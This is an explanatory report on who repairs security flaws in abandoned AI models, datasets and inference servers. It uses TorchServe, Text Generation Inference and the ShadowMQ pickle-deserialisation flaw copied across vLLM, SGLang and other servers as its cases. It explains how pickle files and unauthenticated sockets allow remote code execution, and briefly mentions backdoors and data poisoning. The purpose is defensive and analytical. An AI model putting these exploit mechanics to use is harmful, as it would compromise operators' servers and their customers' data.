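# Who is responsible for security flaws in abandoned AI models, datasets and serving software

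## How an AI product comes to depend on parts nobody maintains

Companies that sell AI products build them largely from parts that other people published. Some are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their weights (the trained numbers that determine how the model responds) are public. Others are public datasets for training or adjusting models, and open-source software for running them. Each part has, or once had, a maintainer, the person or organisation that controls its releases and can publish a fix when someone finds a security flaw. Maintainers sometimes stop because they graduate, change jobs, lose a grant or move to a newer project, but the part usually stays online and in use. A flaw found afterwards can remain in every product that contains the part, and it is often unclear who is responsible for dealing with it.

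Engineers call the publisher of a component "upstream" and anyone who builds on it or uses the result "downstream". An unmaintained component is still available and in use, but nobody has committed to publishing fixes for it.

This kind of reuse long predates AI. *Analyzing the Availability of E-Mail Addresses for PyPI Libraries* (2026) cites estimates that open-source components make up 80% to 90% of the code in commercial systems. To measure the dependence in AI systems, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, counted the dependencies of 48 open-source projects with documented production use. The projects list 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the total is 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. A small product uses only some of the 48 projects, but each one brings its own dependencies, and the company selling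 the product may never have heard of most of them.

### An example: a customer-support assistant

Suppose a company called Larkfield (the company and its product are invented) sells a customer-support assistant to online shops. When a shopper writes in, the assistant first uses a classifier, a model that sorts its input into a fixed set of categories, to work out what the message is about. Messages about late parcels get an automatic reply, while messages about dangerous products go straight to a human.

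To build the classifier, a Larkfield engineer downloaded an open-weight language model that a university research group had posted on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site that hosts models and datasets for download). The engineer then fine-tuned it, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. Some of the examples were Larkfield's own, but most came from a public dataset of labelled customer messages that two doctoral students had compiled. The result is a derivative model, a model made by further training, merging or compressing another one.

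To run the classifier, Larkfield chose an open-source inference server, a program that loads a model and answers requests to it over a network. A cloud-computing firm had written the server and given it away. Larkfield pinned the server to one exact version so that later changes to it could not break the assistant without warning. Pinning is ordinary good practice, but it also keeps out fixes until somebody at Larkfield changes the version number.

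Three years later the research group has lost its funding and the students have graduated. The cloud firm has moved on to other work and archived the server's code on GitHub, the site that hosts it, much as the owners of two real servers, TorchServe and Text Generation Inference, stopped work on theirs. According to GitHub's *Archiving repositories*, archiving makes the code, the list of reported problems, the proposed changes and the releases read-only, and outsiders can only star the project or fork it (make their own copy). An outsider who has written a repair cannot submit it there unless the owner lifts the archive, which the owner can do at any time. The assistant runs as it did before, and the shops that bought it notice nothing.

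| Part | Who published it | Who can change the published original | What Larkfield can do by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A university research group | The group, or whoever now controls its account | Fine-tune a different model |
| Public dataset | Two doctoral students | The students, neither of whom still looks after it | Correct its own copy and retrain |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Larkfield | Larkfield | Retrain or replace it |
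| Inference server | A cloud-computing firm | The firm, if it lifts the archive | Fork and repair it, or move to another server |
| Libraries inside the server | Many separate maintainers | Each library's maintainer | Install newer versions, if the old server still works with them |

With enough time and skill, Larkfield can change its own copy of almost everything in the table. But fixing its copy of the server doesn't protect other companies running the same version.

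### Coding errors, dangerous files and bad lessons

How a flaw is repaired depends on where it is. The first kind is a coding error. For example, the server might pass part of an incoming request to a function that executes it as a command. Anyone who can reach the server over the network can then run their own commands on Larkfield's machine, which security engineers call remote code execution. To repair the error, someone has to correct the source code and publish a new version, and every user has to install it. Most publicly known flaws in AI software are familiar kinds of error. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects that people use to build, run or apply large language models, and classed 81.5% as traditional software weaknesses. The largest group, with 121 vulnerabilities,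 let an attacker reach files outside the folder that the program was supposed to stay in. An ordinary programmer can usually correct a mistake like that, but getting the correction to users requires control of the project's releases.

A model file can itself be dangerous because developers have long saved weights with pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. Pickle turns a Python object into a stream of bytes and rebuilds the object when a program opens the file. To rebuild it, the program calls functions that the file names, so an attacker can write a file that names a function for running system commands and supplies the command. The documentation of Python's *pickle* module opens with a warning that the module "is not secure" and that a malicious file can run arbitrary code as it loads. Yet pickle is the default format for weights in PyTorch, a leading library for training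 models, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page. In the example, somebody who obtained the research group's old password could replace the base model with a file that holds the same weights and a command to copy Larkfield's customer records elsewhere. The command would run the next time an engineer downloaded and opened the model.

The repair here is to remove the file or convert it to Safetensors, a newer format designed by Hugging Face that holds only arrays of numbers behind a short header. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, loading such a file cannot run code. Removing the original from the hub leaves the copies people have already downloaded, and converting it normally begins with opening the suspect file, which should be done on an isolated machine. Sometimes it is better to fix the software that opens the file. Of the 529 vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues traced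 28 to programs that loaded model files without proper checks, one of them in Transformers, Hugging Face's own model library. Fixing a library protects everyone who installs the corrected version from other malicious files of the same kind, which removing a single file does not do.

Neither repair changes what the model has learned. Suppose the students' dataset contained a few hundred messages about overheating appliances, wrongly labelled "general feedback". The classifier learned those labels, so a message about a smoking heater now gets an automatic reply. The code contains no error, and inspecting the weights would probably not reveal the fault. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish "symbolic" artefacts, such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour an engineer can work out by reading them, from "trained" ones, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone. Larkfield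 would have to notice the misrouted messages, trace them to the dataset, correct the labels, then retrain and test the classifier. Training does not give identical results from identical inputs, so the new classifier may also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to heaters. If the students corrected the labels at the source, the existing classifier would not improve, because it keeps no link to its training data.

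An attacker could plant such a fault deliberately. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) places poisoned data and backdoors (behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger) at the data collection and training stages, and tampered weights and unsafe loading code at the packaging stage. It lists records of where the data came from and scans for poison as defences against poisoned data, and digital signatures and isolated loading as defences against tampered files. A valid signature on the research group's file would show Larkfield that nobody had altered it since the group signed it, but would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the file when they signed.

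### How a vulnerability normally gets repaired, and where that stops

The usual procedure is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, part of a guide from CERT/CC, which has coordinated such reports since 1988, divides the work into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. If a researcher had found the command-execution flaw while the cloud firm still maintained the server, they would have reported it to the firm privately and agreed to keep it secret for some weeks. The firm would have confirmed the report, fixed the flaw, and published the new version with an advisory telling users what was wrong and what to install.

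The firm would also have arranged a record in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a description and an identifier, such as CVE-2024-3568 for the Transformers flaw. Numbering authorities, often the vendors themselves, assign the identifiers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority closest to the product has the first chance to do so. If a flaw is already public and that authority declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must judge whether the vulnerability exists and, if it does, direct another authority to assign an identifier. The record must name at least one affected product and should name the repaired versions. Scanners that compare a company's installed software with these records then alert Larkfield, which installs the new version.

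A researcher who finds a flaw after the firm has archived the server may get no reply. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says that a reporter who cannot reach a vendor may publish alone or ask a coordinator to keep trying. CERT/CC treats a vendor that replied at first and then fell silent as unresponsive once at least two weeks have passed without an answer and either the agreed publication date has been missed or, if no date was agreed, six weeks have passed since the last reply. The CVE rules tell numbering authorities to assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, and to tag records that cover only products no longer receiving fixes "unsupported-when-assigned".

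The usual process for fixing a flaw fails at remediation when nobody maintains the software. CERT/CC's table of roles assigns the preparation of patches only to the vendor. A coordinator organises the response and develops workarounds, and the company running the software installs what it receives. When the researcher publishes the flaw, Larkfield learns of it at the same time as any attackers and has no corrected version to install. Larkfield can repair a fork, move the classifier to another server, or block outside access to the old one while it decides.

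A company may have little warning that the server software it uses is no longer maintained. The CVE Program forbids the authorities that assign CVE records to treat the end of support as a vulnerability in itself, which is reasonable because unmaintained software need not have a flaw. But a scanner that relies on CVE records alone will raise no alert when the server is archived. Its first alert will come when a flaw is published, and the company will then have to move to another server in a hurry.

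Even when AI software is maintained, operators often fail to install updates. Wang and colleagues found 63,243 services reachable on the public internet that ran the AI software they studied, and judged that 45.6% had at least one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely. They inferred this from version numbers, so some matches may be wrong. They also studied only popular projects updated in the past year, so the figure most likely reflects operators who had not installed newer versions rather than abandoned software. Part of the difficulty is that publishers of free software seldom know who uses it. Larkfield downloaded the server without telling anyone, so a public notice is about the only way to reach it.

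The procedure fits dangerous files and learned faults less well than coding errors. The CVE rules exclude general-purpose malicious code but allow an authority to count a product that somebody has modified to become malicious. The research group's model with a command added might therefore get a CVE record, while a file that was malware from the beginning would not, and a scanner would miss it. For learned faults, the rules bar authorities from refusing an identifier solely because the technology is AI, but it is hard to find someone to send the report to. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes a note the centre published, which said that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, are open to inputs crafted to make them misclassify. The centre could not work out whom to coordinate with, because the researchers who devised the method had not deployed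 it in any product and nobody had a list of the developers who had. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the CVE Program's working group on AI has stressed that most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves. That may be true of the reports the group sees, but it would not help Larkfield with the heater messages.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

Someone who asks who is responsible for the abandoned server may want to know who can repair it. The cloud firm can, because only it can publish a new version under the original name. Larkfield can repair its own copy. The base model is harder to repair, because the research group could train a corrected version only if it still had the data, the computing budget and someone who remembered how to do it.

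Responsibility may instead depend on who promised to fix the flaw. Open-source licences normally offer software "as is", with no promise to correct it. The CVE Program's *Process for Assigning CVE IDs to End of Life EOL Products* (2020) states that vendors are not expected to investigate or correct flaws in products past the end of support. The cloud firm therefore broke no promise when it stopped maintaining the software. Larkfield, however, may well have promised the shops in its contract to keep the assistant secure, and if so, that promise covers code it did not write.

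A statute can require a company to make repairs even if the company never promised them. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act places such duties on a product's manufacturer, which here would be Larkfield.

If the message about the smoking heater gets an automatic reply and the shopper's kitchen burns, the shopper will seek compensation from the shop or the heater's maker, and the shop may in turn seek it from Larkfield. The two former students, whose labels caused the misrouting, are unlikely to hear of it.

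## TorchServe and Text Generation Inference: two model servers whose owners stopped

Larkfield's archived server is invented, but the same has happened to two widely used ones. Amazon and Facebook (now Meta) developed TorchServe, an inference server for models built with PyTorch. Hugging Face developed Text Generation Inference (TGI), a server for large language models. These owners could still repair their servers but decided to stop.

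### TorchServe from launch to archive

TorchServe had strong corporate backing. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and Facebook, the developer of PyTorch, launched it in April 2020. AWS had a commercial interest in the server because AWS hosted, by its own count, over 83% of cloud-based PyTorch projects, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Partners with Facebook on TorchServe Model Server* (2020). TorchServe's front page on GitHub, which PyTorch still publishes, describes it as the default way to serve PyTorch models on two machine-learning platforms, Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI. The page also links to case studies from Walmart's search team and Amazon's advertising business.

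Much of TorchServe's code came from other projects, and so did some of its flaws. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, a logging library for Java programs, disclosed that an outsider could run commands on a machine by getting a program to log a crafted line of text. TorchServe's front end, the Java program that receives requests, used Log4j and so had the same flaw. Ecosyste.ms' *torchserve*, an entry in a service that collects data on open-source packages, lists two TorchServe releases that month, on 16 and 21 December. Log4j's maintainers were publishing a series of fixes in those weeks, and the dates suggest that TorchServe's team was upgrading the library each time.

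The most severe flaws became public on 2 October 2023, after researchers at Oligo Security had reported them privately. One again came from a dependency, an old version of SnakeYAML, which is a Java library that reads configuration files. A crafted file could make the library build arbitrary Java objects and run an attacker's code, much as pickle can in Python. The advisory rated this flaw's severity 9.9 out of 10.

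The other, rated 9.8, was in TorchServe's own design. The server can fetch a model archive from a web address an operator gives it, and it runs whatever Python code the archive contains. A setting called `allowed_urls` limits the addresses, but by default it allowed all of them. Anyone who could reach the server's management interface could therefore make it download and run their own code. Version 0.8.2, released five weeks before the advisory, upgraded SnakeYAML, but for the download flaw it only added a warning that appears when an operator keeps the default. The advisory held the user responsible for setting the list. Later releases require an access token by default and block the registration of new models after startup unless the operator allows it.

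The ordinary disclosure procedure worked in 2023, though one of the fixes was minimal, and again in 2024, when the security firm Kroll reported two flaws.

The owners tagged the last version of TorchServe, 0.12.0, on 24 September 2024. They later put a notice at the top of the front page and the documentation. Although they headed it "Limited Maintenance", they wrote that no "updates, bug fixes, new features, or security patches" were planned and that vulnerabilities might not be addressed. The notice is undated and gives no reason, but the decision was public by 3 March 2025, when a user opened a GitHub issue to ask why.

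When the PyTorch website published *Announcing the Special Interest Group (SIG) for Ray on Accelerators* (Simpson, 2026) in November 2026, its project menu included vLLM and Ray, which people use to serve models, but not TorchServe. This may suggest why TorchServe's owners stopped maintaining it, but it doesn't establish the reason.

The next flaw became public on 20 March 2025. A script uploaded benchmark results to an Amazon storage bucket without checking who owned it, so an outsider who gained control of the bucket could receive or alter the data. This endangers people who run the benchmarks rather than the typical operator, and the fix looks small. The advisory lists no fixed version. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the repository to 6 August 2025, and by 11 August the owners had archived it.

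The pages they left behind contradict one another. Beneath the notice, PyTorch's *Security Policy* still lists version 0.11.1 as supported, though it isn't even the final release, and gives addresses at Meta and Amazon for reporting vulnerabilities. The front page welcomes contributions and tells readers with questions to open an issue, but GitHub allows neither on an archived repository. Several example commands on that page, the ones a newcomer would copy, turn off the access token that the page presents as a safeguard.

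### Text Generation Inference: a reason, a fix and then silence

Hugging Face told its users more. The front page of its server, *Text Generation Inference* (TGI), has a notice that TGI is in "maintenance mode" and that the company will accept outside contributions only for minor bug fixes, documentation and light upkeep. Hugging Face explains there that TGI started a move towards servers that take their model definitions from its Transformers library, that other servers have since adopted this approach, and that the company now contributes to those servers. It recommends vLLM and SGLang, or llama.cpp and MLX for running models locally.

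A serious flaw emerged while TGI was winding down, and the company fixed it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-0599* (2026), the flaw affected servers running models that accept images as well as text. When a request contained a link to an image, the server read the whole file into memory, whatever its size, before checking whether the request was acceptable. An attacker could link to an enormous file, and the server would download it even if it then rejected the request as too long. TGI's default setup had no memory limit and required no password, so a few such requests might crash the machine. The flaw did not let anyone read data or run commands, and its severity score was 7.5.

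Vulners' *CVE 2026 0599* (2026) dates the original report, made through the bug-bounty platform huntr, to 3 October 2025. Hugging Face released the fixed version, 3.3.7, on 19 December, and huntr published the CVE record on 2 February 2026. Users therefore had more than six weeks to upgrade before attackers could read about the flaw in the record.

It is doubtful that anyone would repair the next flaw. Enterprise DNA's *text-generation-inference*, a directory entry built from automated checks of GitHub, showed in November 2026 that the repository was archived, that 3.3.7 was still the newest release, and that the code had last changed on 21 March. That would put the archiving between late March and mid-November 2026. The evidence for the archiving is one third-party directory, since Hugging Face's own notice mentions only maintenance mode. If the directory is right, the notice is out of date,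 and nobody can submit even the minor fixes it offers to accept.

Hugging Face also did not update its own instructions to the repaired version. A copy of the front page from June 2026, four months after the CVE record appeared, gives commands for starting the server with Docker, which runs software in self-contained packages called containers. Those commands name version 3.3.5, and all versions before 3.3.7 have the image flaw, so anyone who used them at that time installed a vulnerable server.

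### How much is still running

Nobody knows how many companies still run either server, but TorchServe is still being downloaded. Ecosyste.ms recorded 29,643 downloads from PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, in the month before its 2 September 2026 update, nearly two years after TorchServe's last release. It also counted 119 public code repositories that depend on TorchServe and 30 container images that include it, which have been downloaded about 1.34 million times in total.

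These figures reflect download activity more than the number of users. An automated build can download the same package many times a day, while a server installed in 2023 and never touched again adds nothing to last month's total. The container figure is cumulative and may mostly reflect earlier years. Still, the figures show that people or their build systems are installing new copies of software that its owners have said they no longer patch.

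Amazon's own documentation directs some users to TorchServe. In September 2025, a month after TorchServe was archived, the SageMaker guide's page *使用 TorchServe 部署模型* ("Deploying models with TorchServe") still described it as the server PyTorch recommends and noted that AWS preinstalls it in its PyTorch containers. AWS's release notes, *Amazon Deep Learning Containers for PyTorch 2.4 Graviton*, record an update to TorchServe 0.12.0 in November 2024. A tutorial that AWS still has online starts a TorchServe container with the tag "latest-gpu", which normally refers to the newest version available, though every version of TorchServe is now abandoned.

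To customers of those containers, Amazon is a supplier as well as a former maintainer. The 2023 advisories listed updated AWS images with the repair included, and according to the 2024 advisories, people using the containers through SageMaker or Amazon's service for running containers were not affected. A company that downloaded TorchServe for free and ran it on its own machines got an advisory and had to apply the repair itself. The software's licence, the Apache License 2.0, includes no promise of repairs to either group. Minimum support periods set by law are separate from the licence and apply to products.

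There is less data on TGI's use. Hugging Face's page describes the server as running the company's own chat service and hosted model service. Enterprise DNA counted 10,878 GitHub stars in November 2026, 21 more than in July, but starring a project only bookmarks it and doesn't show that someone runs it.

### Why so few vulnerability records

A cautious engineer at Larkfield might look TorchServe up in a vulnerability database before deciding whether to worry. Ecosyste.ms lists six advisories for it in total:

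| Published | Flaw | Severity | Versions listed as affected | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2023 | Outdated SnakeYAML library | 9.9 | 0.3.0 to 0.8.1 | 0.8.2 |
| 2 October 2023 | Downloads models from any address | 9.8 | 0.1.0 to 0.8.1 | 0.8.2 |
| 21 November 2023 | Model archives can write files outside their folder | 5.3 | 0.1.0 to 0.8.2 | 0.9.0 |
| 18 July 2024 | Requests can bypass the list of allowed addresses | 9.3 | Before 0.11.0 | 0.11.0 |
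| 18 July 2024 | Two ports open to the whole network | 8.8 | 0.3.0 to 0.10.0 | 0.11.0 |
| 20 March 2025 | Script trusts an unverified storage bucket | 6.3 | Up to 0.11.0 | None |

The final release, version 0.12.0, falls outside every range in the table, so a scanner that compares version numbers with these advisories will report nothing for it. No new advisories appeared in the eighteen months to September 2026. There are several reasons to doubt that the release is as secure as this record suggests.

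Databases usually list a flaw in a library under the library's name. The SnakeYAML flaw, the most severe of the six, has an advisory for TorchServe but no CVE identifier for it, so a tool that relies on CVE records would miss the flaw unless it also checked the server for SnakeYAML. New flaws in the libraries that TorchServe 0.12.0 installs will also be listed under those libraries. TorchServe's owners used to watch for such flaws with automated tools and update the library versions. Model servers also share code, so a researcher may find a flaw in a maintained server and never check an abandoned one that contains the same code.

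People also have less reason to look for flaws in abandoned servers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a maintained server can expect a repair, credit and sometimes a bounty, but TorchServe's owners have said they plan no patches. The project received no new issues or proposed changes in the year before September 2026 because it is archived. Attackers are still interested in the old flaws, though. In August 2026, the 2023 download flaw scored 35.5% on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. That was higher than about 98% of the vulnerabilities it scores.

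OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1965* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source packages, lists TGI's image flaw under the wrong Python package, `text-generation`. According to Ecosyste.ms, that package is the client, a small library for sending requests to a TGI server. The entry lists client versions only up to 0.7.0 but gives the repaired version as 3.3.7, which is a server version number. A company that has installed only the client therefore gets an alert and can find no version that clears it. Tools that look for Python packages may also fail to alert a company that runs the server from its container, the method Hugging Face calls easiest.

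Automated ratings of whole projects help a little more. Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), rates projects from 0 to 10 on a series of checks. On 11 August 2025 it gave TorchServe 4.1 overall and 0 for "Maintained", because the repository had been archived. A company that refused any component scoring zero on that check would have stopped using TorchServe then, at least five months after the owners' notice. The check covers archiving and recent activity, but does not detect a written notice that the owners have stopped. A project can still look active while its owner is leaving. TGI received 128 commits (recorded code changes) in the year to about March 2026, the month of its last one.

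The same scorecard gave TorchServe 10 out of 10 for its security policy because it has a policy file with contact details and text about disclosure, even though that file lists 0.11.1 as supported. TorchServe got 0 for vulnerabilities, with 101 known ones detected, but that number overstates the danger to someone running 0.12.0. It includes the bypass of the allowed-address list that 0.11.0 repaired, probably because some file in the repository still names an older version. The true figure lies between the six advisories and 101, and an engineer would have to check the installed libraries one at a time to find it.

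### Forking, isolating and migrating

A company still running one of these servers can fork it, wall it off or replace it.

The Apache licence permits a fork, and copying the code takes minutes, but maintaining it takes much more work. In *Simplify and support your TorchServe workloads using Ray Serve Deep Learning Containers*, an AWS blog article reposted by HKU SPACE, three Amazon employees describe what TorchServe's users now have to do: choose compatible versions of everything from the graphics-card software upwards, patch each layer, and trace the subtle failures that follow when one layer moves ahead of the others. Amazon offers a replacement, so its employees have a reason to make the work sound hard, but the size of the projects supports their account. More than 220 people contributed code to TorchServe, and TGI lists 258 packages in the Rust programming language and 135 in Python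 as dependencies. A fork makes sense for a company with engineers who already know the code, or for several companies sharing the work. For Larkfield, which has one classifier to run, it would mean maintaining a second product.

Isolating the server takes less work. By default, TorchServe's five ports accept connections only from the same machine, but its Docker image exposes all five to the host. An operator can keep the ports closed to outsiders, leave the access token switched on, restrict the allowed addresses and load only archives whose code somebody has read. According to PyTorch's policy, running the server in a container does not guarantee isolation from a malicious archive.

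Some attacks, however, arrive through normal use. If Larkfield's assistant passed shoppers' messages to an old TGI server with an image-capable model, an attacker could exploit it just by typing a link into the chat. Closing the server to outside connections would not stop this, because the assistant itself delivers the message. Blocking the server's own outgoing connections would, as would checking messages for links first. Each of these measures addresses a flaw that somebody has already described. Isolation also gets harder to maintain as the libraries around the frozen server age, because a security update to PyTorch may require a newer version of the server than the last one published.

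Migration is the only one of the three that gives the company a maintained server, and the work involved depends on how much the company built around the old one. For TorchServe, Amazon's employees show a model running on Ray Serve, which AWS packages in containers that receive "ongoing security patching", according to AWS's *ML Serving using Ray DLC*. One short Python class replaces TorchServe's custom handler (the code that prepares inputs and formats outputs), the step that packs a model into an archive, and the configuration file. Their example runs one small model on one graphics card, and they note that spreading a model over several machines takes additional software.

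Rewriting the handler is the risky part for Larkfield. If the new code splits or trims messages even slightly differently, the classifier will receive different input from what it was trained on, and some messages will change category without raising an error. To catch this, Larkfield would have to run a few thousand old messages through both servers and compare the results. Moving from TGI may be easier for products that send requests in OpenAI's format, since vLLM and SGLang accept that format too. Products that use TGI's own interface need their calls rewritten.

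Moving to another server also means trusting its owners. Ray and vLLM are now among PyTorch's projects, while TorchServe no longer is. A company that adopts either one should assign somebody to check the project's front page from time to time, because a scanner will not report a notice like TorchServe's.

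## ShadowMQ: one flaw copied into several model servers

vLLM and SGLang, two of the servers that Hugging Face recommends in place of TGI, both have active maintainers. In 2025 they also had a serious flaw in common, because SGLang's developers had copied a file from vLLM. Researchers at Oligo Security, the company that reported the TorchServe flaws of 2023, found nearly the same mistake in six model servers. They published the findings in November 2025 and named the pattern ShadowMQ. By then four of the six had repaired the flaw or switched off the code that contained it.

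Oligo sells software that detects attacks on running programs, and its article ends by describing how that software catches this attack. The projects' own advisories confirm the flaw in the servers they cover, but describe narrower conditions for an attack than Oligo does.

### A socket that runs what it receives

Large language models often don't fit on one graphics card, so a model server splits the work among several processes, sometimes on several machines. These processes have to keep passing messages to one another, and many servers use ZeroMQ, a free messaging library, for this. Each process opens a socket, a connection point for sending and receiving data. ZeroMQ carries plain bytes, but the server's code works with Python objects, so the receiving process has to convert the bytes into objects. The Python version of ZeroMQ has a convenient function for this, `recv_pyobj()`, which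 takes the next message and passes it straight to pickle.

A pickled message can hide a command just as a pickled model file can. With a file, an attacker must wait for someone to open it, but a server that uses `recv_pyobj()` opens every message that arrives. If the socket accepts connections from any network and requires no password or key, anyone who finds the port can send such a message. The server runs the command while it rebuilds the object, so checking the object afterwards can't stop the command.

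Developers can fix the flaw by replacing pickle with a format that holds only data, or by making the socket reject messages from unauthenticated senders.

### What each project did

Oligo's researchers first noticed the problem in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data. The researchers then searched other servers for the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle.

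| Server | CVE record | Advisory or repair | What the developers changed | State in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | JSON instead of pickle | Repaired |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | 29 April 2025 | Messages must carry proof that the sender holds a shared key | Repaired in 0.18.2 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | 6 May 2025 | A newer engine without the flaw became the default | Old engine not repaired |
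| Max (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | msgpack, a data-only format, instead of pickle | Repaired |
| SGLang | None | None | Partial changes | Incompletely repaired |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | None | Nothing | Vulnerable |

Accounts differ on whether vLLM was fixed. Oligo says it was, while The Hacker News, a security news site, wrote at the time that the issue was not fixed but that the new default engine addressed it. In their advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-9PCC-GVX5-R5WM* (2025) reproduces, the maintainers explained that the flaw affected only the old engine, V0, and only when an operator spread a model across several machines. V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0. Because a repair would have been "fairly invasive", the maintainers wrote that they had "decided not to fix this issue" and advised users to keep such clusters on a secure network. GitLab's *CVE-2025-30165*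 (2025) lists 0.10.0 as the first version without the flaw. A company that pinned vLLM before 0.8.0 runs the vulnerable engine unless it has chosen otherwise.

The advisories also make some of these flaws look harder to exploit than Oligo's article suggests. In vLLM, the secondary machines connect out to the primary one, and the severity score of 8.0 is based on an attacker who is already on a neighbouring network and has some access. NVIDIA, which announced the fix in its *Security Bulletin* (2025), describes the TensorRT-LLM flaw as exploitable by an attacker with "local access" to the server, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025). According to GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability*, the Modular flaw affects only versions before 25.6 with one experimental feature switched on.

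Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working model servers. But ZeroMQ is a general-purpose library, so an open socket may not belong to a model server, and the receiving program may not use pickle. We therefore can't tell from the count how many of these sockets an attacker could use.

### How much of it was copying

The evidence for copying is strongest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo's researchers also traced the code in Modular's server to both vLLM and SGLang. They reported nearly identical patterns in NVIDIA's and Microsoft's servers but did not say who had copied from whom. The Hacker News called the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack the root cause, but the researchers may simply have looked there first. Nothing they published shows that vLLM took its code from Meta.

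Some of the projects may have made the mistake independently. `recv_pyobj()` is an easy way to send Python objects between machines. Oligo's researchers point out that documentation rarely warned about it, and that code-generation tools such as ChatGPT repeat common examples whether or not they are safe.

The pattern kept appearing in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes it in KTransformers, another model server, with a severity score of 9.3. In July somebody reported it in LMDeploy, another server. The first report assumed that an attacker would connect to the server's socket. According to *CVE-2026-76850*, a later review found that an outsider instead sends an ordinary web request containing an address, and the server connects to that address and unpickles whatever comes back. Closing the socket to incoming traffic would not stop this if the web interface stayed open.

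The ShadowMQ flaws are examples of unsafe handling of serialised data, which is common in AI software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found this weakness 22 times in 295 GitHub advisories about packages for large language models, as often as command injection and slightly less often than code injection (24).

### Why one repair left the other copies alone

When several products import the same library, each can install the library's fix, as TorchServe's team did with Log4j. But SGLang's developers copied vLLM's file into their own repository, where it became their code, so any later changes vLLM's maintainers made to the original did not carry over to the copy.

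A fix reaches a project that copied the code only if someone there hears about the flaw, remembers or discovers that their code has the same origin, and reworks the patch to fit a file that both projects have since edited. SGLang's maintainers had no patch to adapt, because vLLM's maintainers had left the old engine's code unrepaired and moved users to a different engine. Yet attackers could learn from the vLLM advisory exactly what to look for in any server with similar code, six months before Oligo's article reported that SGLang's repairs were incomplete.

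It's hard to say that vLLM's maintainers should have done more about the copies. Open-source licences allow copying, and maintainers seldom know who has copied their code. vLLM's maintainers did publish an advisory telling their users which engine was affected and what to do about it. SGLang's maintainers could have checked the file's header against vLLM's advisories in a few minutes, but only if one of them had thought to do it.

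A company that installs SGLang is in a worse position because its scanner will probably not connect SGLang to the vLLM flaw. Scanners usually work from the list of packages that a project declares. *JC-Finder* (2025) notes that tools such as Dependabot, GitHub's update checker, depend on such lists and cannot detect copied code. Rasheed et al. (2026), in *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis*, explain that when a developer copies, renames or moves a library, the vulnerable code remains but no longer matches the identity listed in the vulnerability database. A component list built from package names would also miss the copied code. Larkfield's scanner could therefore have a correct record of the vLLM flaw and still not report it in a server containing the copied code.

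Research on other kinds of software suggests that this is common. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) cites a study of npm, the main repository of JavaScript packages, that found 6,292 packages that embedded another package without declaring it as a dependency. Of these, 207 contained vulnerabilities that npm's own checking tool could not detect. A second study it cites measured a median delay of 27 weeks before a fix reached the other variants of a copied file, and a third estimated that dependency analysis can discover only 2.43% of the reuse in the network of projects it examined. None of these studies looked at model servers, so their figures can't be read as estimates for vLLM and its relatives.

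Some tools compare the code itself. *JC-Finder* mentions some that match whole files and others that match individual functions. These tools work best when the copy has changed little, and they wouldn't find the same mistake if a developer had made it independently. For this flaw, it may work better to simply search the server's source code for `recv_pyobj` and `pickle.loads`, then find out where the data comes from. An engineer at Larkfield could do the search in minutes, but working out which network connections can reach each call takes longer and requires some knowledge of the server.

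### SGLang and Sarathi-Serve since the disclosure

In November 2025 neither server had a CVE record for the flaw, so even a scanner that looked up the right package name would have missed it. Oligo calls known flaws that persist without a record "shadow vulnerabilities". The maintainers did not have to consent to a record, but someone had to request one.

Researchers have since obtained several records for SGLang. On 12 March 2026 CERT/CC published a note on three pickle flaws. Two let an outsider run commands over the network if the operator had turned on certain features, one for generating images and other media and one for splitting up input processing. The third was in a script for replaying crash reports. Orca Security, another security vendor, had found all three and scored the first two 9.8. It listed no fix for any of them when it published. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three, according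 to CERT/CC's revised note of 7 April.

In May another record followed, for the part of SGLang that schedules image and video generation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-7301* (2026) states that its socket accepts connections from every network by default. Antiproof, which found the flaw, reports more precisely that the code's default accepts connections only from the same machine, but that every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide changes this to the dangerous setting, which accepts connections from anywhere.

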